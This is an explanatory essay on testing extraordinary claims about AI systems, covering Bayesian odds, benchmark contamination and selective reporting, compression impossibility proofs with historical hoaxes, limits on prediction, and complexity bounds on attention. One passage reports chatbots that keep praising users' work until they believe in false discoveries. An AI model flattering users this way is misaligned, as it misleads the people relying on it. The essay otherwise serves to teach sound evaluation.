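# How to test extraordinary claims about AI systems: impossibility arguments, demonstrations, blind tests and due diligence

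## What the claims are and how evidence should move belief

An extraordinary claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a claim that it does something far beyond what one would expect from comparable systems, costs or theory. Companies make such claims to win customers and investors, laboratories make them to report research, and lone inventors make them too. Some have been fabricated, some exaggerated, and many have turned out to be true. People judging these claims can use mathematical arguments that a claim cannot be true, estimates of what the feat would cost, live demonstrations, scores on standard tests, tests run by outsiders, results that anyone can check, and the company's own records. The value of each depends on exactly what the company is claiming and on what one would expect to see if the claim were false.

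### Four kinds of claim

The most basic claim is that a machine does the work, not a hidden person. A performance claim is about how well the machine does it, such as its test score, its error rate or whether it solved a particular problem. A resource claim is about how much money, time or computing power the work takes. A mechanism claim is about how the system works. For example, a company might announce that it has replaced standard attention in its language model with a method that needs far less computing power. Standard attention relates each token (a short word or part of one) to the others by comparing every pair.

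Announcements usually combine these kinds of claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a language model, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor. That is a claim about performance and a claim about speed in one sentence, and either could be true without the other. Deception can also make one claim true and another false. If a hidden expert is doing the work, the performance can be real even though the machine isn't producing it. An ordinary model under a new label can earn its test score fairly while the account of its mechanism is invented. Someone who judges such an announcement as a whole will believe the claim about mechanism because of a test score that has almost no bearing on it.

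### How claims fail

In the simplest failure, fabrication, the claimant invents the results, the customers or the system itself. Human substitution is older than computers; the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton", had a player inside the cabinet. In modern cases, people may only guide the system. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that when a company announces an AI solution to an open mathematics problem, outsiders often cannot tell how far skilled mathematicians steered the search.

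Selectively reported results can mislead even when every statement about them is true. The mathematician Terence Tao, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), described AI's record on open problems as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." A system that succeeds on one attempt in twenty has about a 95% chance of at least one success in sixty attempts, and an audience that sees only the success cannot tell that system from one that nearly always works. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator" and add that developers often leave the number of attempts and the computing bill undisclosed, which also makes any implied claim about cost hard to assess.

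Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Worried that the model may have been exposed to those flaws, the company built a new version from flaws of the previous three months, and the model scored 39%. The drop shows that scores can depend heavily on the age of the questions, but it doesn't cleanly measure contamination because the newer flaws may also be harder.

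A claim can also be wrong through honest error. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025), addresses people who became convinced they had made a discovery during long exchanges with a chatbot that kept praising it. According to eggsyntax, many more people have fooled themselves this way than have found anything. Sincerity is therefore weaker evidence than it feels, because it makes fabrication less likely but leaves other failures about as likely as before.

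### Odds and likelihood ratios

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence in 1979. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the rule back through the sociologist Marcello Truzzi and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles. Hume weighed the testimony for a miracle against all contrary experience. His maxim, quoted in the wiki entry *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, was that testimony establishes a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

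Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, where 1 to 99 means one chance in a hundred:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

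Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a start-up makes a kind of claim that proves true about one time in a hundred. It gives a polished demonstration, which a company with a working system would manage with probability 0.95 and a company without one with probability 0.5. The system then passes a blind test, in which the people who run and score it do not know the right answers. A working system passes with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't work passes with probability 0.01. The system then passes a second blind test of the same strength.

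| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| Polished demonstration | 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 | 1.9 : 99 | about 2% |
| Pass on a blind test | 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90 | 171 : 99 | about 63% |
| Pass on another, independent blind test | 90 | 15,390 : 99 | about 99% |

The demonstration hardly moves the odds, and a more impressive one would not help if a sham could stage it just as often. Strong evidence gets nearly all its strength from being unlikely if the claim is false. Raising the probability that a genuine system would pass from 0.95 to 1 lifts the likelihood ratio only from 1.9 to 2, but cutting the probability that a sham would pass from 0.5 to 0.05 lifts it to 19.

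People also make mistakes in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, because "the claim is false" covers all the failures above, and some are more likely to pass a test than others. Suppose nine shams in ten rely on contamination or selected results and pass the blind test one time in a thousand. The tenth has an expert hidden behind the interface, who passes half the time. The chance that a sham passes is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.05, so the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to about 18. After the demonstration and this one pass, the probability that the claim is true is about 25%.

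Repeating the test now adds very little evidence. Almost every sham that passed the first time has a hidden expert, who will pass again about half the time, so a second pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 and raises the probability of the claim to about 38%. In the table, two passes raised it to 99%. The 99% figure holds only if the errors of the two tests are independent, meaning that a sham that passed once is no more likely than any other sham to pass again. In practice, a tester gets closer to independence by changing what the test could miss (here, by cutting off any route to a human helper) than by repeating the same test.

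An easy safeguard is to fix the likelihood ratio before seeing the result. eggsyntax gives this advice to would-be discoverers who ask a fresh chatbot to review their work, telling them to decide how much weight its answer deserves before they read it. An investor who decides beforehand what a failed test will mean can more easily resist explanations offered for the failure.

Deming reads Hume more literally, taking extraordinary evidence to be just a very large number of observations, enough to outnumber those on the other side. But the odds form suggests that a single observation can outweigh thousands if it would almost never occur were the claim false. Such evidence may not be rare. Anyone who reads a ten-digit number off a random-number generator reasonably comes to believe something that had odds of ten billion to one against it a moment before. The essay *Strong evidence is common*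 argues that people who work through Bayes' rule explicitly may drift towards middling answers because they underrate how strong everyday evidence can be.

### Why low priors can mislead about AI

The result in that example depended heavily on the starting odds, or prior, and confident priors about AI have proved unreliable. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of original mathematics problems. For Tier 4, its hardest part, mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent weeks on a piece of research and condensed it into a question whose answer can be checked automatically. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that some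 might resist AI for decades. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, consistent with solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, and the model had solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before.

Some of that rise came from repairs to the test, but the models had also improved. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that scores were higher across the board on the new version. There was also reason to suspect contamination, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Cheating would have produced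 a higher score on the 28. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had no such access, reached 88% on the corrected version.

Traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 at 4%, even though they knew that GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%. The market's rules on cost and number of attempts were stricter than a bare test score, so comparing their forecast with the actual score is a little unfair to them. Even so, somebody who started from 4% would have needed evidence favouring the claim by 24 to 1 to reach even odds on something that turned out to be true.

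Deming's argument helps explain the mistake. Deming calls a claim extraordinary only when a mass of evidence supports its exact opposite, so novelty alone does not qualify. Millions of falling stones are no evidence against a flying machine, because a stone has neither engine nor wings. Similarly, the low scores of 2025 were observations of that year's models. Applying them to the models of 2026 required an assumption about how fast such systems improve, and that assumption was the weak part of the reasoning.

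Deming takes the point too far for our purposes. If a new kind of machine starts with no evidence against it, one reported success should be enough to convince us, but start-ups often announce successes that don't hold up. The prior must therefore account for how often similar claims from people in the same position turn out to be true, as well as for what we know about the machine.

It would also be a mistake to believe every claim about AI. Forecasters as a group were about right on benchmark scores in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In a different survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from later results that this was a substantial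 underestimate. Using a single prior for all AI claims would have worked badly in both cases.

The prior should vary with the claimant's record. The demonstration and the single blind test in the table have a combined likelihood ratio of 171. For a laboratory whose earlier claims outsiders have mostly confirmed, prior odds of 1 to 9 might be fair, and the same evidence then gives a 95% probability that the claim is true. For an unknown firm with no published work and a founder who has exaggerated before, 1 to 999 might be fair, and the probability is then 15%. The record has to cover the same kind of claim, because a company that has reported test scores accurately for years may still leave failed training runs out of its cost figures.

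The prior should vary just as much with the type of claim. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 important open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or cared about. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, settled 3% of them, with $300 to spend on each and a requirement to write every proof in a form that a computer could check. The other four models settled none. AI systems had by then resolved several famous open problems, so a claim to have solved one was no longer outlandish. A claim to solve such problems routinely and cheaply deserved a lower prior, even from the same company about the same model. Claims that contradict a theorem deserve a still lower prior, and a good record should raise it only slightly.

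### Who has to decide

The decision to say yes or no to a claim should depend on both its probability and the loss from each kind of mistake. If a wrong yes causes a loss of *Y* and a wrong no causes a loss of *N*, it is sensible to say yes when the probability of the claim exceeds *Y* ÷ (*Y* + *N*).

An investor decides whether to put money in, and at what price. Investors can ask for accounts, code, customer contacts and a test on their own terms before signing, but they lose most of their leverage afterwards. Backing a false claim loses the stake, while rejecting a true one forgoes a gain that may be many times larger. If the gain would be nine times the stake, investing is worthwhile on average when the claim has more than a 10% chance of being true. Venture investors can therefore rationally back claims they think are probably false, which is a reason for others to treat a famous shareholder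 as weak evidence for a claim.

Journalists decide whether to publish a claim and how to word it. They usually work from what the company chooses to show them, public documents, outside experts and whatever former employees will tell them. Reporting a false claim as true promotes it and loses the outlet some of its readers' trust, while rejecting a true claim leaves readers unprepared for something real. Unlike investors, journalists can take an easy middle course by reporting that the company makes the claim and saying exactly who has tested it.

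Regulators can often compel documents and testimony, but usually only after money has changed hands. They face two questions. The first is whether a company deceived its investors or customers. If a regulator believes a false claim, the victims are left without a remedy, and if it disbelieves a true one, an honest firm is put through an investigation. The second is whether a new capability calls for new rules or defences. Preparing for a danger that does not exist wastes effort, but failing to prepare for a real one can leave the public exposed. A regulator may therefore have good reason to start preparing at a probability far too low to justify a fraud case or a headline.

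## Counting arguments from information theory

An impossibility argument tries to show that a claim cannot be true because it conflicts with a theorem, a physical limit or a widely believed mathematical conjecture. The simplest ones come from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data, and use little more than counting. They apply to any claim that a system delivers more detail than it received. The best-known cases concern data compression and predate today's AI, but the same reasoning shows that there are limits to what any model can predict.

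### Why no method shortens every file

Lossless compression shortens a file so that a decoder program can rebuild the original exactly. There are eight files of three bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1), from 000 to 111. Only seven files are shorter: four of two bits, two of one bit and the empty file. A method that shortened all eight would have to turn at least two of them into the same shorter file, and the decoder could not rebuild both from it.

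The same thing happens at every length, because there are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. Gailly (1999) gives this proof in *comp.compression Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for an internet newsgroup about compression. Gailly points out that the proof assumes nothing about the method, so a secret formula or a second pass over the output makes no difference.

Counting also shows how rarely a method can succeed. To shorten a file by *k* bits or more, it must turn the file into one of the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 files that have at most *n* − *k* bits. Dividing by the 2ⁿ files of the original length gives:

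share of files shortened by *k* bits or more < 1 ÷ 2ᵏ⁻¹

So for files of any given length, a single method can save a byte (eight bits) on fewer than 1 in 128, and ten bytes on fewer than 1 in 600 billion trillion.

Ordinary compression programs work because the files people keep are full of patterns, which almost all possible files lack. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, worked out how much those patterns can save. Suppose a source emits symbols independently, and symbol *i* turns up with probability *pᵢ*. The entropy of the source, in bits per symbol, is:

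*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

According to Shannon's source coding theorem, no lossless code can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy *H*, but codes that work on long messages can come arbitrarily close to it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so a record of its tosses does not compress. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, so a record of 1,000 tosses needs about 470 bits on average. Text also has patterns, and the standard program gzip shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 322 megabytes, according to *The Hutter Prize*, a CoRecursive podcast episode about a compression contest.

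Compressing a file a second time does not repeat the saving. NZ Skeptics' *NearZero Inc* (2010) explains that a compressed file is much more random than the original because the method has already removed the patterns. In 1992 the American company WEB Technologies nevertheless announced a program that it said would cut any file above 64 kilobytes to about a sixteenth of its size and, run repeatedly on its own output, reduce virtually any amount of data to less than 1,024 bytes. A vice-president of the company told the magazine *Byte* that the laws of information theory did not apply to the algorithm. When a *Byte* reporter tried a test version, it produced small files, but the files it unpacked bore no resemblance to the originals.

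According to one of the reports that Gailly collected, the company told a caller in July 1992 that testing had uncovered a problem when "four numbers in a matrix were the same value", and that its programmers were trying to eliminate this rare case. If the program was a sincere attempt, the bug may well have resulted from the pigeonhole principle (if eight items go into seven holes, at least two must share a hole). Two inputs with the same output can look to programmers like a rare exception, but every repair moves the clash to other inputs. In August the company conceded that there would be no product.

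### Jan Sloot's film in one kilobyte

Jan Sloot, a Dutch television repairman, said in 1995 he had found a way to store a feature film in a single kilobyte without losing any detail. His Sloot Digital Coding System was supposed to work for any film. Kerstens (2004), in *Alles wat u wilde weten over comprimeren (maar nooit durfde te vragen)*, a Dutch introduction to information theory for investors, lists the demonstrations that followed. Sloot first used a laptop with a card reader, and later a black box the size of a large biscuit tin. When he inserted a 64-kilobyte smart card, films began to play, as many as sixteen at once. Some of the businessmen and engineers who watched put their ears to the box to check that no disk was turning inside.

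The demonstrations attracted major investors. The Dutch investor Marcel Boekhoorn joined in early 1999. Roel Pieper, a board member of the electronics company Philips, saw the system that March, left Philips in May and became chief executive of Sloot's company. Tom Perkins, co-founder of the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, agreed to invest.

Philips's own engineers proposed a better test, in which Sloot would encode an unfamiliar film in one room and somebody would carry the card to an unconnected decoder in another. According to Kerstens, this never happened, partly because of manoeuvring between the investors and Philips and partly because Sloot made excuses. When Sloot showed the system to Perkins on 9 July 1999, the box contained a hard disk, which Sloot put down to technical problems. He died of an apparent heart attack two days later, the day before he was due to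 hand over the source code, and nobody ever found the code. The hard disk was still in the box he left behind and could have held the films, and hidden resources of this sort are a common trick in demonstrations.

The investors could have rejected the claim without opening the box. A two-hour film at 24 frames a second has 172,800 frames, so a kilobyte (8,192 bits) allows about 0.05 bits a frame, or one yes-or-no choice for every 21 frames. Dr. Dobb's' *Perpetual Compression and the Death of a Newsgroup* gives Sloot's figure as 8 kilobytes, which would still allow only about 0.4 bits a frame. Kerstens imagines the dullest possible film, two and a half hours in which the whole screen turns black or white at random once a second. There are 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ versions of it, so telling them apart takes 9,000 bits, or 1,125 bytes, which is more than the 1,024 bytes in a kilobyte.

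Pieper responded to such calculations by saying, "It is not about compression. Everyone is mistaken about that." He compared the system to PostScript, a language for describing printed pages, in which the sender and receiver both have the possible recipes, so the sender need not send the data itself. His argument has some merit. Twenty bits are enough to number a million films, so a one-kilobyte key could easily identify any film ever made if the receiver already had them all.

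But Sloot's receiver did not have them. His design had a fixed store of 370 megabytes, which would hold less than 40 minutes of video at video CD quality. Spronck (2004), in *The Stick of Jan Sloot*, replies to Pieper that a system for any film must give every possible film its own number, with separate numbers for *Citizen Kane*, *Citizen Kane* backwards and a version with a misspelt name in the credits. The store is the same for every film, so everything that distinguishes one film from another has to be in the key. Spronck also argues that the number of possible films is infinite, though a defender could answer this by capping the running time. Even with a cap, he calculates, each byte of the key for a 90-minute film must identify about five seconds of picture and sound, and a byte has only 256 values.

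Pieper later came close to conceding the point. In an interview that Kerstens reprints, he said that Sloot could send the key over a network but would have had to send the database, which he could not do. Kerstens infers that the database held the film. Pieper was a professor of computer science by the time this dispute reached the press, so technical credentials offer little protection against a convincing demonstration.

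### Random data and hidden bits

On 7 January 2002 the Florida company ZeoSync announced that it could shorten "practically random" sequences, though it said it was so far demonstrating this only on very small strings of bits. *Overtaking Shannon's theory?* (Kesteloot, 2002) reproduces the press release. Kerstens reports that the company was seeking $40 million on the promise of 100-to-1 compression. Two days after the announcement, McCullagh (2002) objected in *ZeoSync offers improbable claim of compression breakthrough* that the claimed compression violated fundamental principles of computer science.

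The claim depended heavily on the word "practically", because some data that looks random can be compressed. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, so they compress extremely well, but the results of a million coin tosses do not. Wired's *Firm Touts 'Perfect Compression'* (2002) asked the chief executive, Peter St. George, whether the method could compress random data, and he replied that it would be very hard to agree on what "absolutely random" meant. A tester can avoid that dispute by tossing coins to generate the data. The small scale of ZeoSync's demonstrations also made the claim easier to check. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so the company could have tried to publish a table with a different shorter code for each, but only 1,023 shorter codes exist, even counting the empty string.

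Several of the scientists ZeoSync listed said that they had done an hour or so of work on the project and had never seen the method in action, as Techdirt's *Skeptics Doubt Compression Claims* (2002) recounts, and one asked the company to remove his name. When asked which independent reviewer could verify the claim, St. George spoke of a worldwide test bed to come later that year. Investors paid for such claims even though the proof that they were impossible had been public for decades. In New Zealand, NearZero raised $5.3 million from shareholders for compression software that could not exist, and NZ Skeptics report that the company was in liquidation within a few months.

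Mike Goldman, a sceptic on the comp.compression newsgroup, offered $5,000 to anyone who could take a file of random data, of any length they chose, and send back a decompressor and a compressed file that together took up less space. The entry fee was $100. In *Coding challenge goes wrong*, Toohey (2025) describes how Patrick Craig got Goldman to agree in 2001 to accept several compressed files. Craig asked for 3,145,728 bytes, split the file at some occurrences of a particular character, and removed that character at each split. The pieces came to 3,145,528 bytes. A 156-byte decompressor joined them and restored the missing characters, so the total was 44 bytes smaller than the original.

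Craig had not compressed anything. The decompressor used the points where the pieces ended to work out where the missing characters belonged, and the total did not include the file system's record of those points. An efficient list of 200 positions in a file that long takes nearly 400 bytes, about twice what Craig saved by leaving out the characters. Goldman refused to pay, and Craig, who had wanted to show the danger of carelessly worded challenges, eventually withdrew the claim.

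The compressed size must therefore include the decompressor and any information passed through side channels. Gailly had set out this rule before Craig's entry, applying it to file names, file lengths and the number of times a program must run. Without it, anyone could treat a file as one long number, use that number as the name of an empty file and claim a compressed size of zero. Mahoney, who ranks compression programs by their results on a standard text, adds the decompressor's size to each score. One program in the ranking produces a compressed file of 180,735,542 bytes, and its 11,137-byte decompressor brings the total to 180,746,679.

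Fixing the decoder before anyone chooses the data also closes the loophole. In a wager that Gailly quotes, Steve Tate offered $100 to anyone who first sent in a decompressor and then compressed a file by 20%. Tate would choose the file, which would be at least 100 kilobytes long. The decompressor could be any size, because it could not contain a file that did not yet exist.

### What counting does not rule out

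The counting argument does not apply to lossy compression, because the decoder does not have to rebuild the original exactly. Kerstens says that MP3 typically shrinks music to a twelfth of its original size and that video can shrink to as little as a twentieth, with losses that most people barely notice. No theorem fixes how much loss a viewer will accept, so a claim about lossy video usually needs a test. The Australian company Adams Platform Technology claimed to shrink data by a factor of 200 and put off an independent test for three years. When unhappy shareholders forced one, it showed that the company was using ordinary compression techniques that could not reach that figure.

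A shared dictionary avoids the counting limit in a different way, by storing most of the information in the decoder beforehand. A MIDI file can hold a whole piece of music in a few kilobytes because it lists only the notes, and the player already has the sounds of the instruments. This works well for music on those instruments, but a MIDI file can't reproduce a particular singer's performance.

Generative models, which produce text, images or video from a short prompt, act as very large decoders. A model that turns a one-kilobyte description into a plausible film does not show that Sloot was right. Once the model's settings and random numbers are fixed, each prompt gives one film, so prompts of that length cannot produce every possible film. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out from patterns in its training data. To check whether a system can reproduce a particular film, a tester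 could film a page of 3,000 random digits, which carry nearly 10,000 bits, more than a one-kilobyte key can hold. A system working from such a key might show a convincing page of digits, but it could not reliably show the right ones.

Whether a model's size should count depends on the claim. The Hutter Prize, the contest that CoRecursive describes, counts it, so a language model that beats every compression record still does not win. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which is absurd for compressing one gigabyte of text. But if it saved 200 megabytes more than gzip on every gigabyte, the total saving would equal the model's size after 700 gigabytes. The same claimed saving could therefore be true for a company with a vast archive and false for someone with a single file.

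### Predicting what the inputs do not contain

Prediction has the same kind of limit. If two cases have identical data but different outcomes, a model given only that data cannot distinguish them.

Suppose that 100 people submit identical loan applications and 70 of them repay. A model given only the form does best by predicting that everybody will repay, which is right 70% of the time. The other 30% is irreducible error, which no amount of computing power will remove, but it is irreducible only for that form. Suppose a new question shows that 60 of the applicants have steady jobs. Of those 60, 57 repay, as do 13 of the other 40. Predicting repayment for applicants with steady jobs and default for the rest is right in 57 + 27 = 84 cases.

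If a company reports 95% accuracy on such applicants using the old form, its model must be getting information from a side channel, like Craig's file boundaries. The model may have memorised the people in the test, or the data may include a field that a clerk filled in after the loan went bad.

For numerical outcomes the limit has an exact form. Write *X* for the inputs, *Y* for the outcome and *f*(*X*) for the model's prediction. On new cases, the average squared error splits into two parts:

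E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(E[*Y* | *X*] − *f*(*X*))²]

A model's prediction error has two parts. The first is the irreducible error, which is the spread of outcomes among cases with the same inputs. The second is the gap between the model's prediction and the best possible one, which better methods or more training data can shrink. A disappointing score does not show how much of the error belongs to each part.

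The Fragile Families Challenge shows how hard it is to separate them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Teams received nearly 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether it had faced eviction. They had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organisers had held back.

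The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used modern machine learning. They scored the entries by R², where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Simple regression models with four variables chosen by a researcher did almost as well as the winners. The size of the errors depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on the method it used.

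The scores show that at least this much is predictable, but they do not prove that nobody could do better. The limit appears to lie in the data, since 160 teams are unlikely to have all overlooked the same good method. But they all learned from the same two thousand or so families, a small number for 13,000 variables, and the records had many gaps. A shortage of training data would have held back every team at once, and its effect would have looked much like irreducible error. Unlike with the loan forms, nobody can measure the irreducible error directly, because with so many variables hardly any two families have the same inputs.

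Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock, Clampet-Lundquist and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. This is a reason to be skeptical at first when a company says it can forecast a teenager's future from similar records. But the claim is not impossible in the way Sloot's was. The company might make it believable by showing that it has far more cases to learn from or measures something important that the survey did not cover.

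## Arguments from computational complexity

Counting arguments limit what a system can store or predict, while computational complexity theory, the mathematics of how much work a problem takes, limits how fast a system can be. Its main tool is the lower bound, a proof that any method for a given problem needs at least a certain amount of time, memory or data. A company's claim to do the usual work with a thousandth of the usual computation may seem to violate a lower bound, but such claims often don't, because most lower bounds concern the hardest possible inputs and many rest on unproved conjectures.

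### Worst cases and unproved assumptions

Suppose a company says its program can find any name in an unsorted list while reading only half of the entries. Anyone can refute this by working out which entries the program skips and putting the name in one of them. This argument gives a worst-case bound, meaning that every program that reads too little fails on at least one list, though it may succeed on most lists. If common names tend to come near the top, for example, reading half the list may nearly always be enough.

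That bound has a complete proof, but for harder problems researchers can usually prove only conditional bounds, which hold if some conjecture is true. The best-known conjecture is that P differs from NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. If P differs from NP, as most researchers believe, no polynomial-time method solves an NP-hard problem correctly on every input.

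This conjecture is too coarse to settle arguments about attention. Standard attention takes quadratic time, so doubling the text quadruples the work. A rival might take linear time, so that doubling the text only doubles the work, but both count as polynomial. To separate them, researchers use a stronger conjecture called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns logical formulas made of clauses, each of which mentions at most *k* true-or-false variables. The problem is to find out whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true, and the obvious method for *v* variables is to try all 2ᵛ settings. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) states SETH as the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is some *k* for which the problem takes about 2 to the power (1 − ε)*v* steps or more. If SETH is true, no method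 is much faster than trying every setting once the clauses are long enough. A proof of SETH would also prove that P differs from NP, so an argument from SETH rests on the riskier assumption.

The problem of satisfying a formula can be turned into a problem of finding a matching pair. The variables of a 40-variable formula can be split into two groups of 20, each with 2²⁰ settings, or about a million. Each setting is written as a row of digits, one per clause, with 0 if the setting makes that clause true and 1 if it does not. This gives one list of rows for each group. The formula can be true only if some row from the first list and some row from the second never have a 1 in the same place. Comparing every row in one list with every row in the other takes 2⁴⁰ comparisons, the same as trying every setting of the formula. A method that found the matching pair in much less than quadratic time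 would therefore solve the formula in much less time than is possible if SETH is true.

### What the theorems prove about attention

Attention also works on pairs of tokens. Each token has a query and a key, both lists of numbers. The model multiplies one token's query by another token's key entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. The larger the dot product, the more weight the first token gives to the second. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) showed how to encode a hard pair-finding problem in this calculation.

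They start with two lists of *n* rows of 0s and 1s, and ask whether any row *a* from the first list and row *b* from the second have a dot product of at least *t*. Under SETH this takes nearly quadratic time. They use the first list as queries and the second as keys, scaled up by a number *C*. In the simplest version of attention, the output for row *aᵢ* is:

output *i* = Σⱼ exp(*C* × *aᵢ*·*bⱼ*)

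If no pair reaches *t*, every output is at most *n* × exp(*C*(*t* − 1)). If one pair does, some output is at least exp(*Ct*). With *C* = 2 log *n*, the second bound is at least *n* times the first, so the outputs show whether any pair reaches *t*. A method for computing attention in much less than quadratic time would therefore also solve the pair problem fast enough to make SETH false.

The two cases differ so much that the argument still holds when the outputs contain some error. For standard attention, which rescales the weights so that they add up to one, Duman Keles and colleagues prove the bound for exact results and for results that are off by up to a fixed percentage. They do not prove it for additive error, where every output may be off by some fixed small amount. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) covers much of that remaining case. It presents a nearly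 linear method that works when the numbers in the queries and keys are small enough, and proves that, under SETH, no such method exists once the numbers grow past a threshold.

Alman and Yu's theorem applies even if a company has replaced attention with something else, because it concerns a task instead of a mechanism. The task is to find the most similar or least similar pair in a list of *n* short documents, each reduced to a record of which keywords it contains. Assuming SETH, no method can do this in truly subquadratic time on every large enough input, even if it may return a pair that is only roughly the most similar. Alman and Yu also prove that a single unit of standard attention, with small networks before and after it, can determine whether any pair is more similar than a given threshold.

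Both bounds describe how the amount of computation grows with input length, so neither rules out a method that is 50 times faster at one particular length. They also do not show how often the hard inputs occur in contracts or computer code.

### Subquadratic's claim

On 5 May 2026 Subquadratic, a Miami start-up, launched a language model called SubQ. In *Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026), its chief executive described it as the first large language model in which computing work grows linearly with the length of the text. The company said that at 12 million tokens its architecture needed almost 1,000 times less computing work for attention than other leading models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a further claim that at one million tokens SubQ was more than 50 times faster and 50 times cheaper than those models.

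SubQ uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a few others. The model selects these by content, so they can be anywhere in the text. In June the company published a fuller account, *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, in which Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues state that at 12 million tokens the model attends to 0.13% of token pairs. A text of that length has 12 million squared, or 1.44 × 10¹⁴, pairs. Keeping 0.13% leaves about 1.9 × 10¹¹, or about 770 times fewer. The company rounds this up to "nearly a 1,000x reduction".

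The figure for shorter texts agrees with this. The report gives a 64.5-fold cut in arithmetic at one million tokens, and 12 times 64.5 is 774. The numbers fit a method in which each token looks at about 16,000 others however long the text is. (The number would be about 8,000 if the company counts only earlier tokens, which are the only ones a language model can look at.)

But skipping a pair saves work only if the system can decide to skip it with little computation. Suppose a system attends to one pair in 770 but first checks every pair, and each check takes a fiftieth of the work of attending. The total work is then 0.0013 + 0.02 of the original, so a 770-fold cut in pairs becomes a 47-fold cut in work. Even if the system kept fewer pairs, the cut in work could not exceed 50-fold. Ramirez and colleagues make this criticism of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, whose models use a small network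 to score every pair before selecting some. They calculate that in one DeepSeek model, the scoring starts to take more computation than attending to the selected pairs at about 52,000 tokens, and takes 190 times as much at 12 million.

The company says that SubQ's own selection step is also linear, but describes how it works as "outside the scope of this report". It has therefore kept the extraordinary part of its claim secret. The reduction in pairs alone would account for almost exactly the 64.5-fold cut in arithmetic, so either the selection step takes almost no arithmetic or the count leaves it out.

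None of this conflicts with the theorems. A linear method that reproduced standard attention on every input would refute SETH, but Subquadratic does not claim to have one. Its technical post *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) explains that SubQ computes attention only over selected positions, so it calculates something different from standard attention. The company claims that the difference rarely matters on real text because most attention weights in trained models are close to zero.

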